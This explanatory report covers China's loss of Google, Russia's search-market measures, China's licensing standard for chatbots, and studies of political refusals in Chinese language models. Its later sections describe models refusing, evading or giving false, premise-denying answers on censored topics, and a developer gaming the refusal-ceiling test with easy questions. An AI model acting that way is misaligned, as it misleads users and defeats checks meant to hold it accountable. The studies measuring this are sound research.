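Microsoft kept Bing available in China by filtering its results heavily. Google had filtered its Chinese search site since 2006, but decided to stop filtering in January 2010, after hackers in China attacked the company and activists' accounts. Its departure from China gave economists a rare chance to measure what people lose when a search engine leaves their country. Google never left Russia, where the state has made it less convenient to use.

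### When did China lose Google?

On 23 March 2010 Google began redirecting visitors from its Chinese address to its Hong Kong site. Hussinger and Palladini (2024) write in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* that China blocked the Hong Kong site and Google's search pages in other languages a week later, and that Google stopped redirecting visitors on 30 June. They treat 2010 as the year Chinese users lost access to Google. But Google kept almost a fifth of Chinese search after the move, so many people must still have been able to reach it.

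In *Shadow of the great firewall*, Zheng and Wang (2020) date Google's exit from China to 2014 rather than 2010. On 1 June 2014, its search engine and all its other services suddenly stopped working there, and they have been blocked since. In Zheng and Wang's view, Google had only become less popular before then, because it had lost its Chinese address and no longer promoted itself.

Studies of China's loss of Google depend on the date they use for it, because they compare the years before that date with the years after. If Google was already nearly unusable from 2010, the 2014 block changed little. If it worked tolerably until 2014, studies that use 2010 measure only a partial loss. Users probably lost access in two steps, and each study captures part of the loss.

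### What researchers and firms lost

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same years in a similar, unaffected group. If output grew by 10% in mainland China and by 20% in Hong Kong, researchers using this method would attribute the gap to the loss of Google. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel.

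Hussinger and Palladini compared economists in mainland China with economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan. They chose economics because it needs little equipment and its results appear mainly in journals. After 2010, the mainland economists published about 28% less than the comparison implied, and their work received about 30% fewer citations. Both figures are adjusted for the number of co-authors. Among the quarter whose earlier papers had been cited most, output fell by 39.5%.

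These are very large effects for the loss of one search engine, since the journals stayed online. Some effect is plausible, because more than 80% of the almost 800 Chinese researchers in a *Nature* survey taken shortly before the exit used Google to find papers. But economists with foreign co-authors, who could ask a colleague abroad, still published 20% less. Either a colleague is a poor substitute for a search engine or something else was holding back mainland economists. China had also blocked Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Google Docs in the period before Google's decision, and the method can't easily separate the effect of losing Google search from that of tighter internet controls in general.

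Economics papers often take years to get from first draft to print, so a fall caused by Google's exit should appear gradually. A sharp drop in 2010 or 2011 would point to another cause.

Zheng and Wang compared patents that inventors in China had filed in the United States with patents in similar technologies from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the 2014 block, inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to their own fields, and the estimated value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group. These figures imply an average value of roughly $700,000.

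An 8% loss is easier to believe than a 28% one, and the details favour Google's absence as a cause. The effect was stronger in fields close to science, where inventors need to search the research literature, and weaker for inventors with many collaborators. Another possible explanation is that Chinese patenting was growing fast, which tends to bring in weaker inventions and lower the average quality, but a general decline of that kind would not obviously follow the same pattern.

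*Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* found a similar pattern among Chinese companies after the 2010 exit. Firms that relied on foreign knowledge had a lasting decline in the amount and quality of their innovation. The decline was larger in industries dominated by foreign technology and among firms with few other sources of foreign information. The affected firms also cited fewer foreign patents. Because the study compares firms in the same country, a nationwide change is less likely to explain the result, unless it affected firms that relied on foreign knowledge the most.

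Google's exit also made it harder for investors to check what Chinese companies said about their foreign deals. *Panda Games* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2018) analysed the wording of company announcements and found that, after the exit, those about foreign deals became more optimistic than before, and more optimistic than those about purely domestic deals. The paper concludes that companies took advantage of investors' difficulty in checking. The foreign deals may have improved, but it would be a coincidence if they had done so just when Google left and domestic deals had not.

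### Did Baidu get worse?

These studies measured papers, patents and company announcements, not search quality, and inferred that Baidu was a poor substitute for Google when people needed foreign information. Direct evidence from the time supports this inference. According to the research that Hussinger and Palladini review, Baidu ranked Chinese pages above foreign ones, and in a national survey from around 2011, 44% of respondents complained of junk information on Baidu.

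The studies of Google's exit don't show whether Baidu got worse because its main rival had left, as is often claimed of companies in protected industries. To test this, researchers would have needed to save Baidu's results for a fixed set of queries before and after 2010 and have the same people grade them, which none of the studies did. Baidu's poorly marked paid listings are weak evidence for the claim, because they had already drawn criticism in 2008, when Google was still competing in China.

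### Dragonfly

In 2017 Google began planning a return to China with a censored search app code-named Dragonfly, and most of its employees learned of it from the press in August 2018. The app would have omitted websites that China blocks and returned no results for certain queries, including some about human rights and protest. A prototype linked searches to the user's phone number. More than a thousand employees signed a protest letter, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

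Supporters of a censored Google for China argue that it would be better for Chinese users than no Google. The natural experiments give this argument some support, because economists and firms apparently suffered from losing the Chinese site that Google closed in 2010, even though it was censored too. Very little of what an economist or engineer looks up is forbidden.

But Dragonfly, unlike the old site, would have tied search histories to phone numbers, which identify the people searching. Chinese authorities can demand records from companies that operate in the country, so Dragonfly would have put dissidents in new danger even as it gave economists a better way to find papers. No study of patents or publications measures that danger.

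### Free access for students in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what people in China would do with an uncensored internet, using about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, one of them among the best in the country. They set aside the 331 students who already used a tool to get around the national firewall. From December 2015 they gave about two-thirds of the rest, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to such a tool. The provider's server recorded which foreign sites the students visited.

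Only 55% of the students who received the tool without further encouragement activated it. Overlooked emails are unlikely to explain the low figure, because 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service in the same period activated it within a week. The students who did activate the tool spent almost no time on blocked news sites.

A random subgroup also received encouragement for four months. In the first two, newsletters described foreign news sites and their different coverage of sensitive events, with no visible effect. In the next two, students could earn $2.50 per quiz by answering a question whose answer was on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Their reading of the site rose from nearly nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and much of the increase lasted after the payments ended. About 23% of this group later paid to renew the tool.

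Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated how much they would value foreign news. The newsletters had already described the sites, so ignorance of them can't have been the main obstacle, and $2.50 would hardly have overcome serious fear of punishment. Reading the news also changed students' opinions. By the end, the newly exposed students reported 21.3% less trust in the government and were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI.

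In the experiment, access alone did little to change students' reading of political news. But students who received no encouragement and actively used the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including 17.5 minutes on Google's services, more than on any other company's. That is about two hours a week on Google, compared with the few minutes that payment could get them to spend on the *New York Times*. The researchers could not see what the students searched for, because the traffic was encrypted, but the figures fit the studies in which losing Google hurt economists and inventors in their ordinary, unpolitical work.

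The experiment also understates demand, because it could only randomise students who had not already bought a tool. The 331 who had were willing to pay 70% more for one than the others. About 24% of participants dropped out before the last survey, at similar rates in every group. Students in Beijing in 2015 faced little legal risk, since no Chinese law then dealt explicitly with such tools. Students in a stricter period might respond less, even to payment.

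### The Android settlement in Russia

Russia had a strong search engine of its own, Yandex, without removing Google, though Yandex was weaker on phones. In April 2015, when the communications ministry drew up a plan to replace foreign software, search was one of the few fields that foreign products did not dominate, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

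Most Russian smartphones ran Google's Android system, and Google required manufacturers to install its own apps. Yandex complained to the Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS), which ruled in September 2015 that Google had broken competition law and fined it 438 million roubles ($7.8 million) in August 2016, according to *Google reaches $7.8 mn antitrust settlement with Russia* (2017). On 17 April 2017 a Moscow court approved a settlement lasting six years and nine months. Google agreed to let manufacturers install rival apps and set other search engines as the default. It also had to show users a choice screen that offered Google, Yandex and any other engine that signed a commercial agreement. Mail.ru was the only other engine to sign one.

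Users of Google's Chrome browser got the choice that August. Fortune (2017) reported that Yandex then had about half of all Russian searches but only 32.6% of those on mobile devices. The gap suggests that some Russians who chose Yandex on a computer used Google on their phones because it was preinstalled.

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, measured what happened next and compared it with two similar interventions. Turkey had no choice screen but forced Google to change its contracts with phone makers. In the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries and three neighbours, Google showed a choice screen on new Android phones only. The table gives average shares of mobile search in the 18 months before and after each intervention:

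| | Google before | Google after | Yandex before | Yandex after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 67.1% | 58.0% | 30.7% | 40.3% |
| Turkey | 96.8% | 86.5% | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| EEA | 98.5% | 98.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Google's share rose by 0.7 points in other European countries over the Russian period, so the effect in Russia is 9.8 points (9.1 + 0.7) by simple comparison. The full estimates range from 7.6 to 12.2 points, depending on the comparison countries and years. The version published in 2025 gives more than 10 points for Russia and less than one for the EEA. The economists attribute this difference partly to Yandex, because a choice screen changes little unless it offers a rival that people know and consider good enough.

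Google's own figures show the same trend continuing. In January 2019, Google and Yandex each had 49% of searches on Android phones in Russia. By November, Yandex led by 54% to 44%. These figures come from *Android in Russia* (Wang, Richardson and Proctor, 2023), a set of internal slides from December 2019 that became evidence in an American antitrust case.

The slides list two causes. One was the choice screen, whose effect grew as people replaced their old phones. The other was Yandex's marketing, on which it spent four to eleven times as much as Google, and its deals with phone makers to place its apps prominently or make its engine the default. The settlement had made such deals easier, so the 10-point effect comes from the settlement as a whole. Decarolis and colleagues also count the settlement's effects from April 2017, four months before the choice appeared in Chrome, which would make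 their estimate slightly too low.

Part of Yandex's gain in Russia may reflect satisfied users, but market share can't show how large a part. People who pick Yandex from a list of three have expressed a preference, at least for a familiar name, while people whose new phones came with Yandex may simply not have changed it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025) reports an experiment with American users. When the researchers changed Google users' default to Bing, many did not switch back, which the study attributes to inattention. Merely requiring people to choose a search engine barely raised Bing's share. But Google users who were paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and many wanted to keep it.

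The settlement hardly counts as protection, because it weakened one company's control over the default and left every user free to choose Google. The European Union later obtained a similar remedy. Russia's measures since then have been different.

### Fines, forbidden searches and shutdowns

In December 2021 a Moscow court fined Google 7.2 billion roubles, then almost $100 million, for repeatedly failing to delete content that Russia bans. A fine of 21.1 billion roubles in July 2022 was nearly fifty times the antitrust fine, but it could have little effect on Google's behaviour because the company had stopped selling advertising in Russia in March and its Russian subsidiary was heading for bankruptcy after the authorities seized its bank account. Russian broadcasters whose YouTube channels were blocked separately won penalties that doubled every week. By October 2024 these totalled about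 two undecillion roubles (a 2 followed by 36 zeros), which nobody expects to collect.

Fines change what Google shows only if it gives in or leaves. Google still handles nearly all the Russian searches that do not go to Yandex, but it has no advertising income there, and so little commercial reason to improve its Russian results. The conflict could therefore harm users by making those results worse, but market shares would not reveal this.

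Since 1 September 2025, Russian law has made it an offence to deliberately search for "extremist" material online and gain access to it, including through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location. The fine is 3,000 to 5,000 roubles (about $40 to $60). The material includes thousands of items on a Justice Ministry list, ranging from neo-Nazi texts to religious and political writing. Earlier rules targeted people who published or spread such material.

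The fine is small, but few people know what is on the list, and a cautious person may avoid a whole subject. An audit of search results would not detect this, because the engines may return the same results as before. A better test would compare how often people searched for sensitive subjects before and after September 2025, with neutral subjects and Russian speakers in other countries as controls. The law also gives nervous users a reason to prefer Google or a foreign chatbot for such questions, because Yandex must answer requests from Russian investigators.

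Mobile internet shutdowns in Russia favour Yandex over Google. From May 2025 Russian authorities cut mobile internet in many regions, saying that Ukrainian drones used the networks to navigate. That September the digital ministry published a list of services that would keep working during the cuts. It included government sites, the social network VK, large online shops and Yandex, but not Google. Yandex is therefore the only large search engine available during a shutdown to someone without a fixed connection.

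Even Yandex's results are less useful then, because links to sites that are not on the list won't open. This resembles the effect of the authorised-domain lists on Chinese search engines, except that the mobile network does the filtering and users can see which links fail. An AI answer at the top of the page presumably still loads, since it comes from Yandex's own servers, so readers may get a summary that they cannot check against the source pages.

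### The certificates of 2026

The latest push towards Yandex came when banks and other Russian sites lost their security certificates. Banks and other large organisations have been switching to national certificates, which Yandex's browser accepts but some foreign browsers do not. Customers who open a bank's page in a browser that does not accept these certificates may see a warning or no page.

In early August Yandex Browser became the most downloaded app in Google's Russian app store, according to Kommersant. Yandex's main search app had 12% more monthly users in August than in June. Kommersant also attributes the app's 31% growth since August 2025 to the certificates, but the app must already have grown by about 17% by June 2026 (1.31/1.12 = 1.17). If the trouble with the banks began that summer, as the download chart suggests, it explains less than half of the year's growth.

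Chrome lost little of its audience, so most people seem to have kept it and perhaps opened their bank in a second browser or in the bank's own app. But Yandex Browser searches with Yandex unless the user changes the setting, so a person who installs it to pay a bill also gets a new default search engine. Many will probably keep that default, as in the American experiment. Yandex says more than 95 million active devices now use its browser. The digital ministry plans to introduce a new classification of security certificates for websites on 1 March 2027.

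## How China licenses language models

China's rules for chatbots apply before the public can use a service, whereas Russia's measures against Google influence which service people choose. A company must test its language model against a government standard and file it with the CAC. If the company later breaks the rules, the authorities can order corrections or suspend the service.

The legal basis for licensing is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve values that includes prosperity and friendship. In practice, the phrase refers to the bans that follow it in the article, such as those on inciting subversion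 or separatism, harming the nation's image and spreading false information. A technical standard turns these vague bans into lists and pass marks.

Suppose that a start-up in Hangzhou wants to offer the public a general chatbot.

### When the rules begin to apply

Article 2 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempts companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a start-up needs nothing from the Cyberspace Administration of China while it tests a model internally. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April 2023 draft required an assessment of every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The narrower wording probably exempts a tool that only removes noise from recordings, but a general-purpose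 public chatbot can hardly avoid the requirement.

*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), distinguishes two ways for a start-up to offer a service to the public. If the start-up trains its own model, it files the service with the national CAC. If its app calls a model that another company has already filed, it registers the app with the CAC's local office. Registration is presumably less demanding because the underlying model's owner has already done the tests, but Article 9 still makes every provider responsible for its output as a producer of online content.

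China's "filing" process works as a licence rather than a simple notification, because services must complete it before their public launch, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, a think tank in Bratislava.

### Choosing the training text

The start-up chooses to train its own model, so it has to work through the standard. The first version, TC260-003, was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps nearly all the figures. The T marks it as a recommended standard, but its purpose is to support filing, so a company that ignores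 it risks being unable to launch its chatbot.

Both versions define unsafe content by the same 31 risks, in five groups. Each group has its own minimum number of forbidden keywords and test questions:

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as stolen trade secrets | 5 | none | 20 |
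| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | none | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 2 | none | 20 |

Many of these risks would worry a regulator anywhere. The political ones are in the first group, next to terrorism and pornography.

Before the start-up copies text from a source, such as a web domain, a data supplier or a public dataset, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" content, meaning any risk from the first four groups, it must leave out the entire source. It repeats the check after collecting the text. For example, if 60 of 1,000 sampled pages from a foreign newspaper fail the check, the start-up must leave out the whole newspaper, including the 940 pages that passed.

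The start-up then filters what remains and tests the result. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand and find at least 96% of them clean. Software must check at least a tenth of all the text and find at least 98% of that sample clean. A collection of a billion documents could pass with 20 million forbidden ones in it, so the model may well learn about the events that the censors want to hide, and the company has to train it not to talk about them.

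The 2024 version also banned training on information that China blocks online. Taken literally, this ruled out the *New York Times* website, no matter how few of its pages were objectionable. The 2025 version's rules on data sources do not repeat the ban. Companies may train on foreign text if they combine it "reasonably" with Chinese text, but neither version gives a ratio.

### Testing the answers

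The start-up then trains the model on sample answers. It must teach the people who write and grade these answers the relevant law, test them, and have a second person approve every example that concerns safety. It must also make safety one of the main measures of the model's quality during training.

The start-up then builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random. Human reviewers and software check the answers separately, and each must find that at least 90% contain none of the 31 risks. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and everyday users mostly ask about other things, so a model that gives 100 bad answers in 1,000 on the test would probably give fewer in everyday use.

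The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, because the standard defines "model-generated content" as unprocessed output. A company therefore has to build the censorship into the model's parameters, because adding a strict filter to an uncensored model isn't enough to pass. If the company releases the weights, copies used abroad contain the censorship too.

The start-up also needs a filter with a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it has to update every week. The minimums in the table add up to only 2,500 keywords (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so the company chooses most of the list itself, much as Baidu and Bing write their own rules for search.

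### Why a model that refuses everything fails

A company could try to pass by training its model to refuse any question that touches on politics. The model would do well on the 1,000 questions, because a refusal contains no subversive content. To prevent this, the standard includes two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

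The questions that the model must answer have to include at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs" (people whom the state honours for dying in its cause). A nervous developer would rather avoid many of these questions. Since the answers must also be free of the 31 risks, the safest way to pass is to give the official account. The limit on refusals therefore helps keep chatbots useful, but it also pushes companies from hard censorship towards soft censorship.

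The rules differ for specialised chatbots. A medical chatbot, for example, does not have to answer questions about Chinese history, but its developer must then move that subject to the bank of questions the chatbot refuses.

The ceiling on refusals is weaker than it looks because, as CEIAS points out, the questions are not public and the companies probably write them. A developer could fill the history category with questions about the Qin dynasty and pass easily, even if its chatbot declined most questions about the twentieth century. In outside tests, Chinese models refuse a large share of political questions. The 2025 version includes the 95% and 5% marks only in an appendix of reference methods, but its main text still requires companies to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

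### Filing, release and afterwards

The start-up puts the results into an assessment report. Under the 2024 version, it could do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and it had to mark each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part. If the company did not meet some provisions, the report concluded that it "partially" met the requirements. TC260 did not say that such a report must fail, so the CAC was presumably free to decide.

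The start-up submits its file through the local cyberspace office. In Beijing, filings took an average of two months by February 2026, after the city introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Once the chatbot is public, it must display the model's name and filing number. The start-up must check what users type and suspend those who keep entering forbidden content. In 2024 the threshold was three times in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 version lets each company set its own number, provided it tells users. If the chatbot produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the company to stop it, correct the model through further training and report the case to the authorities. Inspectors can also demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm.

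Chatbots with human-like personalities now have to meet extra rules, which the CAC and four other departments announced in April 2026. The rules cover the service from launch to closure and forbid companies from passing users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026).

The number of services that have been through the procedure is growing fast. The CAC completed 238 filings in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026. The totals below combine the CAC's notice of November 2026 with earlier counts from CEIAS, from the regulatory news service MLex in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and from the business site TMTPost in TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026):

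| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

App registrations have overtaken filings. In September and October 2026, 224 apps registered and 133 services filed, so most newcomers now build on another company's approved model. The CAC's notices cover only successful applicants, so they do not show how many companies gave up or are still waiting.

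### Enforcement

The CAC enforces the rules partly through campaigns. On 30 April 2025 it announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* (2025). Most of the campaign's declared targets were problems such as fake faces, cloned voices and missing labels on AI-generated content, but they also included unregistered AI services.

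Shanghai seems to account for most of the national removals. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported on 12 June that the city had removed about 2,700 AI agents and 820,000 posts. If Shanghai counted the same way as the CAC, that was 77% of the products and 85% of the content removed nationwide. The national totals may therefore reflect the zeal of local officials more than the amount of misuse.

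The campaign also made companies change their practices. Shanghai's regulator told the social network Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and the shopping company PDD to remove unauthorised AI products and content. Xiaohongshu fine-tuned its models to reduce risks, and Douyin simulated attacks on its own systems. Alibaba, the video app Kuaishou and the model developer MiniMax worked on labels embedded in files to mark content as AI-generated. Alibaba's Tongyi platform tightened its control over data.

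Another Chinese authority, the National Cybersecurity Information Center, cited 35 apps in May 2025 for illegally collecting personal data, including the popular chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

A second campaign began in April 2026, and its first targets included unfiled models and weak content filters, Xinhua reported in July. By then the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, four times as many as a year earlier, and over 6 million pieces of content. Huawei added a check for filing numbers and labels to its app store, which makes it harder to distribute an unfiled chatbot to Huawei phones. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. Zhipu, the developer of Qingyan, built a model to catch users who change the direction of a conversation to get around the rules. DeepSeek added software that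 looks for manipulated samples in its training data.

None of these accounts names a developer that the authorities punished for a politically wrong answer. Such cases may stay private, or the tests and filters may leave few to punish. Penalties under the Interim Measures start with warnings and orders to correct the fault, unless another law or the seriousness of the case calls for more. For a company with millions of users, the main threat is the suspension of its service.

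### Downloadable models

The rules are much less clear about open weights. The Interim Measures don't mention them. Both versions of the standard define a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, and publishing a file of parameters may not count as offering such a service. A developer can probably post a model for download without filing it, especially on Hugging Face, an American site that China blocks and where most developers share models.

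The duties begin when someone in China uses the downloaded model for a public chatbot. Under the 2024 version, a company that built on another developer's model had to use one already on file. The rule gave Chinese developers a reason to file their open models, because other Chinese companies could then use them legally. It also kept foreign open models out of public services unless someone filed them.

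Models that run on a phone fall between a download and an online service. The 2025 version requires the phone to store a keyword library, update it whenever the phone is online, and log safety events. Ten such services completed their filings between July and October 2026. Foreign companies follow the same procedure. In November, Apple completed a filing that extended its generative AI service in China to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in the business newspaper Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

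An early comparison shows how the treatment of downloads affected answers. In early 2024, Yu put the same political questions to Chinese models on Hugging Face and on their Chinese platforms for *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. When Yu asked whether governments should punish people for mocking national leaders, the downloadable version of Alibaba's Qianwen defended free speech, while the version on a Chinese platform answered that it depended on the type of regime. DeepSeek gave pro-Party answers in both places, so companies apparently differed in how much censorship they built into the parameters. Yu used only a few questions, and some models changed their answers when asked again. TC260 finished its document, which includes a test of unfiltered output, at about that time, so later downloads may be closer to the public services.

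### Did licensing slow Chinese developers?

The filing procedure delays a model's launch but not research. Two months is a long time for a chatbot company, and the wait may be longer elsewhere, since the figure comes from a city that boasts of its filings and had already shortened the process. But Article 2 exempts work that isn't public, so the start-up can train its next model while the first one waits. After a major update, the standard requires only a new in-house assessment. The CAC recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026. Companies must have updated far more than one model in that time, although they may have filed some new versions as new services.

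The rules probably burden small companies more than large ones, because updating keyword lists weekly and question banks monthly and employing staff to monitor answers costs roughly the same whether a chatbot has ten thousand users or a hundred million. Large companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax, also helped draft the 2025 version of the standard, so they can probably meet its requirements. The American research centre CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete so hard and replace their models so often.

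The rules also protect Chinese developers from foreign competition. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they do not comply, and few foreign companies would train their models to avoid the 31 risks. That leaves Chinese companies with a large home market where their competitors face the same restrictions.

Yu judged in 2024 that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. This fits the design of the standard, which barely affects mathematics and programming. But it does not show how good the models would have been without the rules, and no other country offers an obvious comparison, as Hong Kong and Taiwan did for the loss of Google. Researchers could at least measure the delay by comparing a model's release date abroad with the date it completed its filing in China.

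## What Chinese language models refuse to say

The questions that Chinese companies use to test their models for the CAC are not public, so outsiders have to write their own. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models less than 3% of the time.

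### The experiment with 145 questions

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, wrote the questions in June 2023, two months before China's rules on generative AI took effect. They drew the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Every question had the form "Please tell me about", and the subjects ranged from Tank Man to China's charity law.

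They sent the questions in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, through each model's API, the interface by which other software uses a model. A response counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human judges more than 90% of the time, but it misses long evasions. The table gives the results, using the least random setting where Pan and Xu tried several:

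| Model | Country | Year | Refused | Completely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36.5% | 22.6% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | China | 2023 | 31.7% | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | US | 2023 | 2.8% | not assessed |
| GPT-4 | US | 2023 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 | US | 2023 | 1.3% | not assessed |
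| GPT-3.5 | US | 2023 | 0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | 0% | 8.0% |

In Pan and Xu's supplement, BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues and local protests. It refused least on China's leaders and policies, and the other Chinese models followed a similar order. Search engines, by contrast, heavily censor results about Xi Jinping, whose name triggers hundreds of rules on Baidu. A chatbot can repeat Xi's official biography, but there is probably no approved account of Tank Man.

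The Chinese models also gave shorter responses. BaiChuan averaged 172 characters, against about 513 for GPT-3.5. Much of this gap comes from refusals, which are short. Without them, the Chinese models' averages ranged from about 250 characters for Ernie Bot to about 450 for ChatGLM, compared with about 320 for Llama 2, about 390 for GPT-4 and nearly 1,000 for GPT-4o. Pan and Xu conclude that the Chinese models' answers are still shorter on average, but that depends heavily on GPT-4o's long responses, and length is the weakest of their three measures.

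On accuracy, a response counted as completely wrong if it lacked the key facts. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot did much worse than the American models, while BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as GPT-4. But BaiChuan's low error rate is misleading, because the model refused most of the questions it might have got wrong. The percentages appear to include refusals in the total. If so, BaiChuan was wrong in about 21% of the answers it gave (8.3/39.8) and DeepSeek in about 36% (22.6/63.5).

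Some wrong answers denied the premise. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China showed that he was a democracy activist, and added that everyone must obey the law. Other answers avoided the point, such as a reply about internet censorship that left out the national firewall and said the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

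The third kind of wrong answer contained invented facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. These answers are the hardest to interpret, because any model makes things up about people who rarely appear in its training text. Liu may be rare in that text because censors deleted pages about him, so even an unintended error could be an indirect effect of censorship.

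### Could something else explain the gap?

Chinese models may refuse more because they learned from Chinese text, from which censors have removed material. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. Every model refused somewhat more often in Chinese, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger, so the language of the question is not the main cause. The test is weaker evidence about the training text as a whole, since a Chinese developer may also have left out sensitive material in English.

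Pan and Xu picked out 30 less sensitive subjects, including Xi Jinping, the domestic violence law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often than the full set, and their answers were about as long as those of the American models other than GPT-4o. If technical weakness or a different intended use explained the refusals, the Chinese models should have done badly on these subjects too.

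This is good evidence against general weakness. But Pan and Xu confirmed their choice of the 30 subjects by checking that Baidu had information on them. Chinese training text also covers the subjects that Baidu covers, so the comparison can't fully separate deliberate refusal from gaps in the data.

The third test compares models released before and after the rules took effect in August 2023. ChatGLM, released before, refused far less than the three later Chinese models, while American models showed no such change. This is consistent with the law causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is the only early Chinese model in the comparison, and its academic origins could explain the difference equally well. A better test would compare versions of one developer's model from before and after the rules.

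Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Their figures may also understate the restrictions ordinary users encounter, because they used the API rather than the public apps. In manual tests, Ernie Bot sometimes suggested changing the topic and then erased the whole conversation. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025, so the percentages describe models that companies have since replaced.

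### Filters around the model

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara looked for signs of filtering and trained censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked it in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet.

DeepSeek's R1 returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk", on four topics and a blank reply on eight. It gave no reasoning on these 12 topics (1.9% of the total), so a filter probably blocked them. On another 72 topics (11%), its reasoning used words from the topic but its final answer used none. Many of these answers changed the subject. These topics mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action.

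None of 20 harmless topics produced either result, but the sample is small. If R1 dropped the subject on 11% of harmless topics too, a sample of 20 would contain no such case about one time in ten (0.89^20).

Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct what R1 would have answered without interference. They gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" often appeared only in V3's answers, while R1's answers on broad themes more often used words common in the *People's Daily*, such as "innovation". Some of this may be an artefact, because V3 received R1's reasoning as if it were a question and may have commented on the reasoning instead of the topic.

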